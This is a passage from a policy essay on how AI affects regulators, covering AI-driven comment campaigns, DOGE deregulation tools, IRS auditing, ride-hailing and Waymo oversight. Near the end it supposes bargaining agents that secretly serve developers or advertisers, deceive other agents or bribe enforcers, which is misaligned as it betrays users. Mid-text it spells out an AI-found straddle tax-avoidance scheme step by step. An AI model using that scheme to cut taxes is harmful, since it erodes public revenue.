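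Broughel's main evidence that comments can be produced cheaply comes from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. This happened before generative AI could write a plausible comment for almost nothing.

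Caputo states that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings, but cites an article from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The article is too early to be good evidence of what has happened since.

A campaign against air-quality rules in southern California is a more recent test. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, had spent nearly two years on rules that would have charged fees on gas heaters and encouraged manufacturers to sell electric ones. It estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Its board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. In June 2025, the board rejected them by 7 votes to 5.

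The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. His lobbying firm's clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, though he did not say who paid for the campaign.

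Many of the emails may have been fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Staff contacted 172 people named on the comments. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of fakes could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

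Whether AI wrote the comments is less clear. CiviClick's chief executive confirmed that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages but denied using them in this campaign. Environmental groups didn't believe him and asked the state attorney general to investigate.

Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board banned or penalised gas appliances. Klink credited CiviClick with making "the ultimate difference", but he had run the campaign and was speaking in a sponsored article.

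AI's role is less doubtful in a case from Sydney. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a go-kart track that stood to lose its lease because of competing demands on a car park. Its operators appealed for help on social media, and supporters using AI sent the city council 3,682 submissions on a development application, almost all in favour. The previous record was 800.

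The operators boasted that the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read. That is about 94 words per submission. Someone reading at an ordinary speed could read them all in about three working days, so the 45 days must include a lot of other work or be an exaggeration. The supporters also seem to have been real people who wanted to keep their track, so the council learned something true about public opinion, even if it may have found their enthusiasm tiresome.

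None of these cases tests the lemons argument, which concerns comments that look expert, because these campaigns relied on quantity. A large volume of comments has little legal force in a federal rulemaking, but it can frighten a local board whose members are elected or answer to politicians. The most immediate danger from easily produced comments may therefore be to bodies that treat comments as a measure of public opinion.

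Scully and Henderson, who write for the advocacy group RadicalxChange, propose software that looks for positions shared by people who usually disagree. Ten thousand copies of one letter would then count as a single view. They designed it for letters to Congress, where it might work well, but it would be much less useful for the brake rule, because a lone engineer can be right about ice even if nobody else agrees. The California agency is considering a secure portal for comments, which could make it harder to use people's names without their consent but would not stop a real person from sending an AI-written bluff.

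### AI that drafts and repeals rules

Federal agencies have started using AI in rulemaking too. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies are developing AI tools to sort public comments, and that the Treasury has a tool that can identify rules to rescind and draft the rescission documents.

DOGE had the most ambitious plan. A *Washington Post* report quoted in Public Citizen's *WaPo* describes a July 2025 presentation about a tool that would examine roughly 200,000 federal regulations. DOGE expected to mark about 100,000 of them for removal, mostly through the tool, with some staff feedback. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the tool had already written "100% of deregulations". According to Thubron in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, DOGE aimed to eliminate half of all federal regulations before the anniversary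 of President Trump's inauguration.

DOGE also offered such a tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The department's slides, HUD (2026), say that the software will research the law behind each regulation, so that "all you do is review the spreadsheet with recommendations". It then drafts the documents and can analyse hundreds of thousands of comments in a few minutes. The slides tell employees that they fully control which regulations stay, but FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that DOGE presented elimination as "the default case". An employee who wanted to keep a rule would have to argue against the software's recommendation before anyone outside the department had commented.

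The Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to write new rules. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it didn't need perfect or even very good rules, according to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained. "We want good enough," he said. "We're flooding the zone." Two employees said the system could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds, according to Undark (2026). Others were alarmed, because the department's rules help keep planes in the air and gas pipelines from exploding.

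Drafting text quickly with AI doesn't necessarily save much time overall. Scully and Henderson cite a report that lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives now spend longer cleaning up AI-written text from members' staff than it would take to write it from scratch.

These plans support Broughel's point about incentives. Soon after taking office, Trump ordered agencies to eliminate ten existing rules for every new one, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Officials under that order have a strong reason to repeal rules quickly and little reason to look for comments that support keeping them. AI does much more to help officials repeal rules quickly than to encourage them to look for those comments.

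Agencies could also overwhelm the public with repeals. To remove 100,000 rules between July 2025 and the anniversary in January 2026, the government would have had to repeal more than 700 every working day. Even if agencies bundled many repeals into each notice, a small charity for disabled tenants could hardly check which repeals affected its members, let alone comment on them. The charity would probably need an AI model to read the notices, while the department used another to read the comments.

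### Whether agencies still listen

The California vote is the best evidence in this section for the forecast that AI will weaken the administrative state. A campaign that may have used thousands of people's names without permission helped defeat a rule that regulators had worked on for nearly two years. But nobody has established that the campaign used AI, and industry lobbying was defeating rules long before AI.

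The federal plans point towards a more active state, though some of that activity would be removing its own rules. Hollowing out, by contrast, would leave the rules in place. Drafting rules faster would not necessarily increase state capacity. The Department of Transportation would still need inspectors to check the trucks, while the federal government is cutting its expert staff, and courts could strike down rules that the department had justified badly.

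Mann's concept of despotic power is more useful here, because notice and comment is a form of routine negotiation with civil society that courts enforce. An agency that decides first and has software write a polite answer to every objection might satisfy a judge while avoiding the negotiation. It would gain some despotic power without getting better at making trucks safe.

The federal evidence best fits Broughel's forecast of a government that issues and repeals more rules but listens less. But that evidence is mostly slides, plans and remarks at meetings, and the same software could help an agency find the driver's comment about ice. Repeating the Government Accountability Office's survey would be a good way to find out which happens, especially if the auditors compared proposed and final rules themselves. If agencies finish twice as many rules but comments change far fewer of them, Broughel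 will have been right. Caputo's hopes would look more realistic if comments changed more rules and more of those changes came from people who had never been able to afford a lawyer.

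## Tax avoidance and tax auditing with AI

Tax is a good test of the two forecasts because they predict opposite outcomes. In his Foundation for American Innovation scenario for 2032–2035, Hammond expects US tax revenue to fall and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit a much smaller share of returns. He attributes this to income shifting from labour to capital and to AI accountants making everyone's affairs more complicated, for example with convoluted partnerships. If AI instead makes surveillance cheap, the IRS should be able to check every return against records of what people earn and own.

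AI could hollow out and strengthen the administrative state at the same time, in the "legibility arms race" that Bullock and colleagues foresee. A tax office can easily see the income of a nurse who earns only a hospital salary, but it has much more trouble seeing the income of an investor who owns 5% of a partnership that owns parts of nine others, three of them abroad. Until recently, only rich people could afford the lawyers to set up such a structure, but a cheap AI adviser might lead a dentist to try it too.

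### Avoidance and evasion

Tax avoidance means legally arranging one's affairs to owe less tax, and tax evasion means illegally not paying tax that is owed. A plumber who puts $5,000 into a pension to reduce his taxable income is avoiding tax. If he leaves $5,000 from cash jobs off his return, he is evading it.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes "viable" tax strategies from "correct" ones. A viable strategy has a reasonable basis in some legal text, which may be enough to spare a taxpayer who disclosed it from a penalty. A correct strategy would also survive in court. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope that nobody will examine them closely.

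More auditors can stop evasion and defeat strategies that are merely viable, but only a change in the law can stop a correct strategy. Correct strategies also don't add to the tax gap, the usual measure of lost revenue, which is the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. If AI found a lawful way for every dentist to halve their tax bill, revenue would fall but the tax gap would not widen. The IRS projects a gap of $696 billion for 2022, including $539 billion from people underreporting tax on their returns, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

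### Cheap advice and the chance of an audit

Economists' standard model of deterrence treats hiding income as a gamble. Someone hides tax of *t*. With probability *p* the IRS audits the return, and the person then has to pay the tax plus a penalty at rate *f*. The arrangement itself costs *c*. On average, the gamble pays

*t* − *p*·*t*·(1 + *f*) − *c*

Suppose the tax is $10,000, the chance of an audit 5% and the penalty 20%.

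| | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Tax hidden | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Average cost of audits | $600 | $600 |
| Cost of the arrangement | $12,000 | $200 |
| Average result | −$2,600 | +$9,200 |

In this example, nearly all of the deterrence comes from the adviser's fee, because the expected cost of an audit is only $600. With the human adviser, the gamble pays only for people with about $12,800 or more of tax to hide. The AI adviser lowers that threshold to about $213, which most people who pay income tax would meet.

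The IRS would have to raise the chance of an audit to about 82% to deter the $10,000 gamble once advice costs $200. If the IRS kept the chance at 5%, Congress would have to set the penalty at more than 18 times the tax. If the strategy is viable enough to escape a penalty, the chance of an audit would have to reach 98%.

Actual audit rates are far below these levels. The IRS started about 307,000 audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 and processed almost 162.8 million individual returns, or roughly one audit for every 530 returns, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026). The IRS audits rich people more often. For the 2021 tax year, it audited 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more, but only 0.9% of those with $1 million to $5 million, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*.

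The model leaves out honesty and the fear of prison, which keep many people from cheating even when it would save them money. But it also assumes that every audit uncovers the arrangement, which is optimistic if an AI adviser designed it to be confusing.

### Reporting by employers and banks

For most wages, the IRS can discover hidden income without an audit, although the calculation assumes it can't. Employers send the IRS a form showing what they paid each worker, and banks and brokers do the same for interest and investments. Computers then match these forms to people's returns. In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 cases this way and assessed $5.9 billion in additional tax, or about $6,000 per case. In another 592,773 cases, it used the forms to prepare returns for people who hadn't filed.

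If matching catches 95% of unreported wages, a taxpayer who uses the $200 adviser to hide $10,000 of tax loses $1,600 on average. Better advice hardly changes this, because the tax agency already has the employer's form. The nurse's salary therefore stays visible to the agency however good her software is, unless she can turn it into another kind of income.

Reporting by third parties also weakens part of Hammond's argument. A shift from labour to capital does not automatically make income harder to see, since brokers report dividends much as employers report wages. Tax is harder to check when nobody independent knows the right figure, such as the value of a private company or the expenses of a small business. Partnerships are especially difficult because they pay no income tax themselves but pass profits and losses to their partners, who may also be partnerships.

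Taxes on reported income have kept revenue up so far. Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, about 7% more than two years earlier after inflation. Audits brought in $6.5 billion, or about 0.12% of that. Audits also raise revenue indirectly, because some people pay only for fear of being audited, but the small direct share explains how audits can fall steeply without an immediate effect on the budget.

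### AI that finds tax shelters

Blair-Stanek and two colleagues have worked for several years on Shelter Check, a proposed AI system that would find tax-minimising strategies before accountants and lawyers do. The technology did not look promising at first. In 2023, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 on one of the group's own tax problems, and GPT-4 got it wrong, as the group pointed out in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023).

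Their 2025 study used 36 known strategies, most of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Public descriptions leave out details to avoid helping imitators, and a tax lawyer needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy. Many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, so writing out even a known scheme could cost $9,000, which makes the $12,000 fee in the example plausible.

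OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 each received the relevant law, the client's situation and the goal, and had to produce a complete tax strategy. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies would work, and 7 of Claude 3.5's 36. In another test, three newer models had to fill in a missing step, and the best one got it exactly right slightly over half the time.

One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be entirely new. It uses a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 80% of a fund that holds a straddle with $100,000 at stake.

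1. The fund closes the losing bet and passes $80,000 of the loss to the taxpayer.
2. The other investors add money until the taxpayer's share is only 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer's share of the gain is $20,000.

The taxpayer reports a loss of $60,000 even though the two bets cancelled out. Closing both in the same year avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles. The other investors have a taxable gain of $60,000, so the scheme presumably works best if they pay little tax.

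The same models were poor at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers broke one step in each strategy so that no expert would accept it, and Claude 4 still called 20 of the 36 viable. Such errors hurt a tax agency more than a reckless taxpayer, because the agency's lawyers waste time on every false lead they follow up, while the taxpayer loses money only if somebody audits the bad strategy.

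All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores almost certainly understate what current models can do. Better models would also help the government. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) translated tax rules into computer code and let simulated taxpayers search for profitable sequences of moves. Translating the law is expensive, and their system is a prototype covering a limited number of rules. But a government that finds a loophole can close it for everyone, if the legislature is willing. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five, so as not to help tax avoiders.

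This evidence comes from tests of what models can do. It doesn't show how many people already use AI to complicate their returns, and nobody has yet measured the large increase in AI-designed partnerships that Hammond predicts.

### Fewer auditors at the IRS

Congress gave the IRS $79.4 billion in extra funding in 2022 but had taken back $53.4 billion of it by March 2026, according to *Snapshot* (2026), a report from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The IRS hired auditors with the new money but later lost them.

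| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Audits started of people with incomes over $400,000 | about 35,000 | about 58,000 | about 43,000 |
| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10 billion | $6.5 billion |

By January 2026 the audit and collection staff had shrunk further, to 17,517. Across the agency, 31,273 people left in a year as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. They included about a third of the revenue agents, who examine the financial records of individuals and businesses, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). The division that audits small businesses and the self-employed stopped opening new audits in March 2025 and did not resume for the rest of the fiscal year, because managers did not know what staff they would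 have.

These cuts cannot explain the whole decline. Partnership audits fell by two-thirds in 2024, while the IRS was still hiring, partly because of a reorganisation and delays in training. According to the inspector general, the IRS audited 2.7% of large partnerships (those with assets of at least $10 million) in 2011 and less than 0.1% in 2023. The audit rate had therefore collapsed before there were any AI accountants, which Hammond expected to destroy it in the 2030s.

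The number of large partnerships more than doubled over those years, to nearly 335,000. Vien (2026) reports in *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* that the IRS expects about 469,800 such returns in 2026. The unit that reviews partnerships has lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees, which leaves more than 540 of these returns per remaining employee. AI advice might account for some of the recent growth, but rising asset prices would also push more partnerships over a fixed $10 million threshold.

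Other kinds of enforcement have held up better. Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5% in fiscal 2025, and Treasury officials told Reuters that it rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. But 87% of the 2025 total came from collecting debts that the IRS already knew about. The IRS can collect such debts by sending reminder letters, but it cannot discover that way that a partnership's losses are artificial.

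### AI at the IRS

Officials in the current administration have said AI will find better audit targets and let the IRS investigate with fewer staff, although The Accountant notes they have published no comprehensive plan. The IRS is signing contracts for the technology, according to Money (2026).

The IRS had 126 uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 were meant to improve compliance or detect fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. Most give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to audit.

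The cuts hit these projects too. The IRS's research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI. A separate technology team lost half its staff and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. One official told GAO that the agency might never use a model for ranking returns because there might be nobody left to do the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would produce less data for training new models, or for retraining old ones when the law changes.

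Audits of large partnerships show what can happen after a model flags a tax return. A model analysed more than 282,000 large partnership returns from 2021 and flagged 1,617, of which the IRS chose 150 for closer review, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS is missing the biggest offenders*. The IRS selected 82 for audit. By December 2025 it had closed 36 of those audits, 92% of which led to no change in the return, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS watchdog cites resource limits, duplication in partnership audits*.

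The rate for all partnership audits was 47%, but the gap does not necessarily mean that the model failed. Auditors can close a case quickly when they find nothing, and 43 of the audits, perhaps the most difficult ones, were still open. An auditor who lacks the training to follow money through nine partnerships may also miss many problems. The IRS would have had trouble telling whether the model was at fault, because TIGTA (2025) had found that it needed better ways to evaluate the models it was already using.

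In a separate campaign, the IRS wrote to partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. Some ignored the letters, and others sent explanations that the IRS rejected. Computers had found the discrepancies easily, but the IRS had too little time and too few people to carry out audits before the legal deadline. In April 2024 it decided to audit none of these partnerships, so those that ignored the letters fared no worse than those that replied.

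### Audits of low-income workers

For years the IRS used software to choose many of its audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers. These audits are cheap because software flags a doubtful claim, the IRS sends a letter, and the claimant has to mail back proof, for example that a child lives with them. Someone who moves often or does not understand the letter may lose the credit despite being entitled to it.

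In 2023 researchers from Stanford University, the US Treasury and other institutions estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although the agency does not record race. Most of the difference arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit. The researchers found that a model designed to detect the most unpaid tax would not have selected Black taxpayers at a higher rate. Models did so when they were designed to find wrongly paid credits or to minimise the number of audits that found nothing. The IRS later said it would substantially reduce audits of people claiming the credit.

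TIGTA (2026) suggests that a high share of audits that end without changes to the return may be a sign of inefficiency. That is a reasonable way to judge audit software for partnerships, but an agency under pressure to reduce the share could do so most easily by going back to auditing poor families with simple returns.

There are signs that the IRS is again shifting towards audits by mail, which are cheaper. In fiscal 2025 the additional tax it proposed after these audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion. After in-person audits it proposed $19.1 billion, down from $24.1 billion two years earlier. These figures do not show how many of the letters went to people claiming credits. But an agency that automates what it can and loses the staff to do the rest will tend to enforce the law almost perfectly against nurses and cleaners, and hardly at all against investors with complicated partnerships.

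### Bogus firms in India

The best test of whether a good model is enough comes from India. Under a value-added tax, a shop can subtract the tax its suppliers have already paid from the tax it owes. A shop that owes 18,000 rupees can buy a fake receipt showing 100,000 rupees of supplies, claim that the supplier paid 18,000 rupees of tax, and owe nothing. The supplier exists only on paper and disappears before anyone asks it for the tax.

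Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, trained a model on several years of tax returns from one Indian state to identify these bogus firms. Inspectors then visited firms the model had flagged. The researchers held back a random group of flagged firms from inspection to measure the effect of the visits.

The model was accurate, and inspectors often found no firm at the address. Yet the inspections did not significantly increase the number of registrations the tax department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered. Bullock and colleagues describe the same department's late follow-up.

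Barwahwala and colleagues blame both this friction and selection bias, which can make a model look more useful than it is. For instance, a model trained on firms that officials have already caught may be best at finding the ones they would have caught anyway.

A later Indian policy got better results by relying less on inspectors. *GST Blocking* examines what happened when the government blocked tax credits issued by firms that had not paid the corresponding tax. The worst offenders were about 0.3% of taxpayers but accounted for 60% of the excess credits. They stopped issuing credits without payments, but they did not start paying tax. Many seem to have shut down, as one would expect of firms that never had any real business. Because the fake receipts were no longer worth buying, the government did not need to find the fraudsters or prove anything in court.

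### Data, staff and model quality

When someone other than the taxpayer knows the right figure and has to report it, access to data decides whether tax authorities or tax avoiders have the advantage. Governments gained that advantage for wages and bank interest long before modern AI. They could extend it by requiring more third parties to report, or by refusing a tax credit until the matching payment arrives, as India did. But access to data depends partly on trust, and immigrants who fear that the IRS will give their addresses to deportation officers may stop filing.

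Where no independent record exists, having enough staff matters more than having a better model. Suppose that half of the 1,617 partnerships the model flagged owe an extra $1 million each. If the IRS audits 82 of them at random, it can expect to recover $41 million. A model that picked only partnerships that owe more would raise this to $82 million. Auditing all 1,617 would recover about $808 million without improving the model.

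The administration answers that AI will let each auditor do more. If an agent with AI could finish three times as many audits, an agency that had lost a third of its agents would still complete twice as many as before. That is quite possible, because AI can read thousands of pages in minutes, and it would weaken the case for rehiring. But so far the IRS has started 30% fewer audits of individuals in a year, so any such gain has yet to appear. Someone also has to defend the audit results when taxpayers object, probably with long AI-written letters like those German judges now receive.

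Model quality could become decisive later, if AI carries out whole audits and the law lets an agency rely on them. For now it favours taxpayers slightly, because they can use the newest model as soon as it comes out and need only a plausible argument that nobody checks. Hammond is right that the IRS is losing track of complicated income, but the main reasons up to 2026 are budgets and staffing, and the fall in total revenue he predicted has not begun. An early sign that AI was becoming the main cause would be many people with ordinary incomes, such as dentists and plumbers, setting up partnerships they could not have afforded before.

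## Private substitutes for public regulators

Many agencies do jobs that private firms could also do, and Samuel Hammond expects people to leave those agencies for private services run with AI. His model case is ride-hailing. The IRS is an exception because taxpayers can't choose a rival to it.

### Taxis and ride-hailing in New York

Cities license taxis partly because a passenger who hails a cab knows nothing about the driver. Uber and Lyft instead had their apps track every trip and let passengers rate the driver. In his 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond wrote that taxis in markets like New York fell from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years. In his view, this moved control of the market from a public commission to private platforms.

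The city's own figures show a large but slower fall. The table combines the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018) and *2020 TLC Factbook* (2020).

| Share of daily trips | Yellow and green taxis | Apps | Other car services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| First half of 2018 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| 2019 | 25% | 69% | 6% |

Taxis never had 90% of this market. Pre-booked car services already carried about 500,000 passengers a day, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2014 Taxicab Fact Book*. For a 90% share, taxis would have needed nine times as many passengers, or 4.5 million a day, but yellow taxis made only about 360,000 trips a day in 2016.

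Hammond's numbers fit the data better if he was comparing taxis only with the apps. Uber made 36.3 million trips in the city in 2015, or about 99,000 a day (Schneider 2016, *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City*), so taxis probably still had about four-fifths of taxi and app trips. Their share fell to roughly a quarter by 2019 and to around 10% during the pandemic. In September 2020, app trips were at 60% of their level a year earlier and taxi trips at 21% (CNYCA 2020).

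Most of the apps' customers did not come from taxis either. Between 2016 and early 2018, the apps gained about 347,000 trips a day while taxis and car services together lost about 110,000, so more than two-thirds of the apps' new trips did not replace taxi or car service trips.

Taxi trips rose by 16% in 2025 but reached only 57% of their 2019 level, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026). Uber is one reason for the recovery. In a recent month, it forwarded more than 800,000 ride requests in Manhattan to taxis, according to the commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026).

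### The city's rules for Uber and Lyft

Hammond's claim about who governs the market has held up worse than his claim about taxis. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses taxis, also licenses Uber, Lyft and their drivers. It had about 103,000 licensed drivers in 2010 and 180,169 at the end of 2025. New drivers must still give fingerprints, pass a drug test and take a 24-hour course, according to the commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

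The commission also gained new powers in 2018, when the city council paused most new licences for app cars and let the commission limit their number. The commission has kept the limit, and the number of licensed for-hire vehicles fell from 120,126 in August 2019 to 103,618 in early 2026. New applicants can get a licence only for a wheelchair-accessible car. In 2026 the companies must also send an electric or accessible vehicle on at least a quarter of trips.

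In 2019 the commission set a minimum payment per trip. The companies got around it by sometimes locking drivers out of their apps, and some drivers said they lost nearly half their income. The commission voted for protections against these lockouts in June 2025. To enforce its pay rules, it requires the companies to report each driver's earnings and the time and place of each trip. A taxi inspector could never have learned this much about drivers who took cash from strangers, so the platforms have made the trade easier for the city to observe.

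Uber and Lyft did win the power to set their own fares, whereas the commission sets the price of a taxi hailed on the street. In London, the transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, and the company had to go to court to keep operating.

Uber arrived in New York in 2011, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Number of Monthly Trips by for Hire Services, New York City*, and the cap came seven years later. The city's slow response supports Hammond's view that governments lag behind companies, and a seven-year delay could matter more with a technology that changes faster than ride-hailing did. But the commission had about 555 authorised posts in fiscal 2025 and passed twelve sets of rules that year, which suggests that platforms have not replaced it.

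### Robotaxis and the road-safety agency

The next step after ride-hailing is the driverless car, which leaves no driver to license. Hammond predicted that by the early 2030s, when most cars on the road drive themselves, the road-safety agency NHTSA would feel "lost for purpose". Self-driving cars are still far from a majority, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave regulators plenty of work in 2026. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles when it recalled all of them that November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

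In January, one of Waymo's cars hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened inquiries. In November, NHTSA began examining whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

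California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted faster. On 11 November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars after some entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

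The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted them in the state. Just over a week later, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer at first but did not stay stopped after something briefly got in the way. Waymo had already updated the software to address that problem.

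All this happened even though the cars are, on average, much safer than human drivers. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58.

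An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general result. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

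Quartz (2026) points out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cars have also driven too few miles for anyone to conclude much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so ordinary drivers would cause only three or four deaths over Waymo's total mileage.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided on Highway 101, so that incident wouldn't appear in its crash statistics either. But a road crew has good reason to care about three cars driving into its work zone. Waymo's cars all run similar software, so any of them could make the same mistake the next night. Somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable, and Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer.

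California could keep a whole self-driving fleet off its freeways by changing one permit, whereas it has to catch and prosecute dangerous human drivers one at a time. Automation reduced the work of enforcement here, as it did with Tesla's rolling stops. If most cars eventually drive themselves, NHTSA may need fewer people to study drunk drivers and many more who understand driving software. The agency would still have a purpose, though it could well fail at it, especially if it can't hire those software experts.

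### Séb Krier's bargaining agents

Ride-hailing companies replaced some rules with ratings. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, would go much further. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes that everyone have a personal AI agent that knows what they value and bargains with other people's agents over noise, traffic, pollution and building. Many uniform rules would then become unnecessary. The proposal is the most detailed account of how AI could replace regulation without a new regulator, though Broughel calls it a fantasy.

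In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck wants to use a residential street. The residents' agents ask for a "clean air fee", and the truck's agent pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach a hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once.

Suppose 40 households live on the street. The fumes from one truck bother 39 of them a little, and each would accept 10 cents. The last household has a child with asthma and wants $5. The street's total price is therefore $8.90. The table shows everyone's combined gain or loss, compared with the truck taking a detour.

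| | Detour would cost $12 | Detour would cost $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks may always drive through | +$3.10 | −$2.90 |
| The city bans trucks | $0 | $0 |
| Agents bargain | +$3.10 | $0 |

Bargaining does at least as well as either rule in both cases, because the truck drives through only when the trip is worth more than the harm. Bargaining would do this on millions of streets without a council having to study any of them.

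But the example assumes that residents have a right to clean air. If trucks had the right to use the street, the residents would have to pay the truck at least $6 to take the cheaper detour. They should be willing to, since the fumes cost them $8.90. But if the family with the asthmatic child can afford only $1, the residents can raise just $4.90 and the truck drives through. The starting right determines who pays and, when people are poor, can also determine whether the child breathes the fumes. Krier accepts this and calls the allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights courts have already defined and leave changes to democratic politics.

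Hold-outs are harder to deal with. If the detour costs $12, a resident who would be happy with 10 cents can demand $3. The residents' combined price is then $11.80, and the truck's operator still pays it. If two residents try this, the combined price is $14.70, so the truck takes the detour and the residents get nothing.

Krier suggests that homeowners in disputes over new buildings join a bargaining club. Each member privately tells the software the lowest price they would accept, and the club makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same payment, so exaggerating that price should not bring anyone more money.

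This would fail on the street with the truck. Paying all 40 households the $5 that one of them needs would cost $200. The club could offer everyone 25 cents, or $10 in total, but it would have to overrule the family with the asthmatic child. A club that can impose fumes on a member by majority vote is a small government, and like any government, it would need rules to protect minorities.

Krier's other remedy is a tax on the price people claim. At a rate of 1%, a homeowner who demanded $10 million to allow a development would owe $100,000 a year. The tax would discourage bluffing, but it would also fall most heavily on people with the strongest reasons to object. If a coalition blocks a project, Krier also wants it to compensate everyone who loses as a result, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents.

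Agents may also be unequal. Krier expects good ones to become cheap, as smartphones did, and suggests public vouchers for people who can't afford one. A reader replied on the Cosmos Institute blog, where the essay appeared, that agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do, so a rich person's agent could deceive the others or bribe whoever enforces the deals.

An agent might not be loyal to its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an agent may also serve. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents, but a user would probably never notice if an agent sold their clean air for 8 cents instead of 10. A company that did this a million times could divert $20,000.

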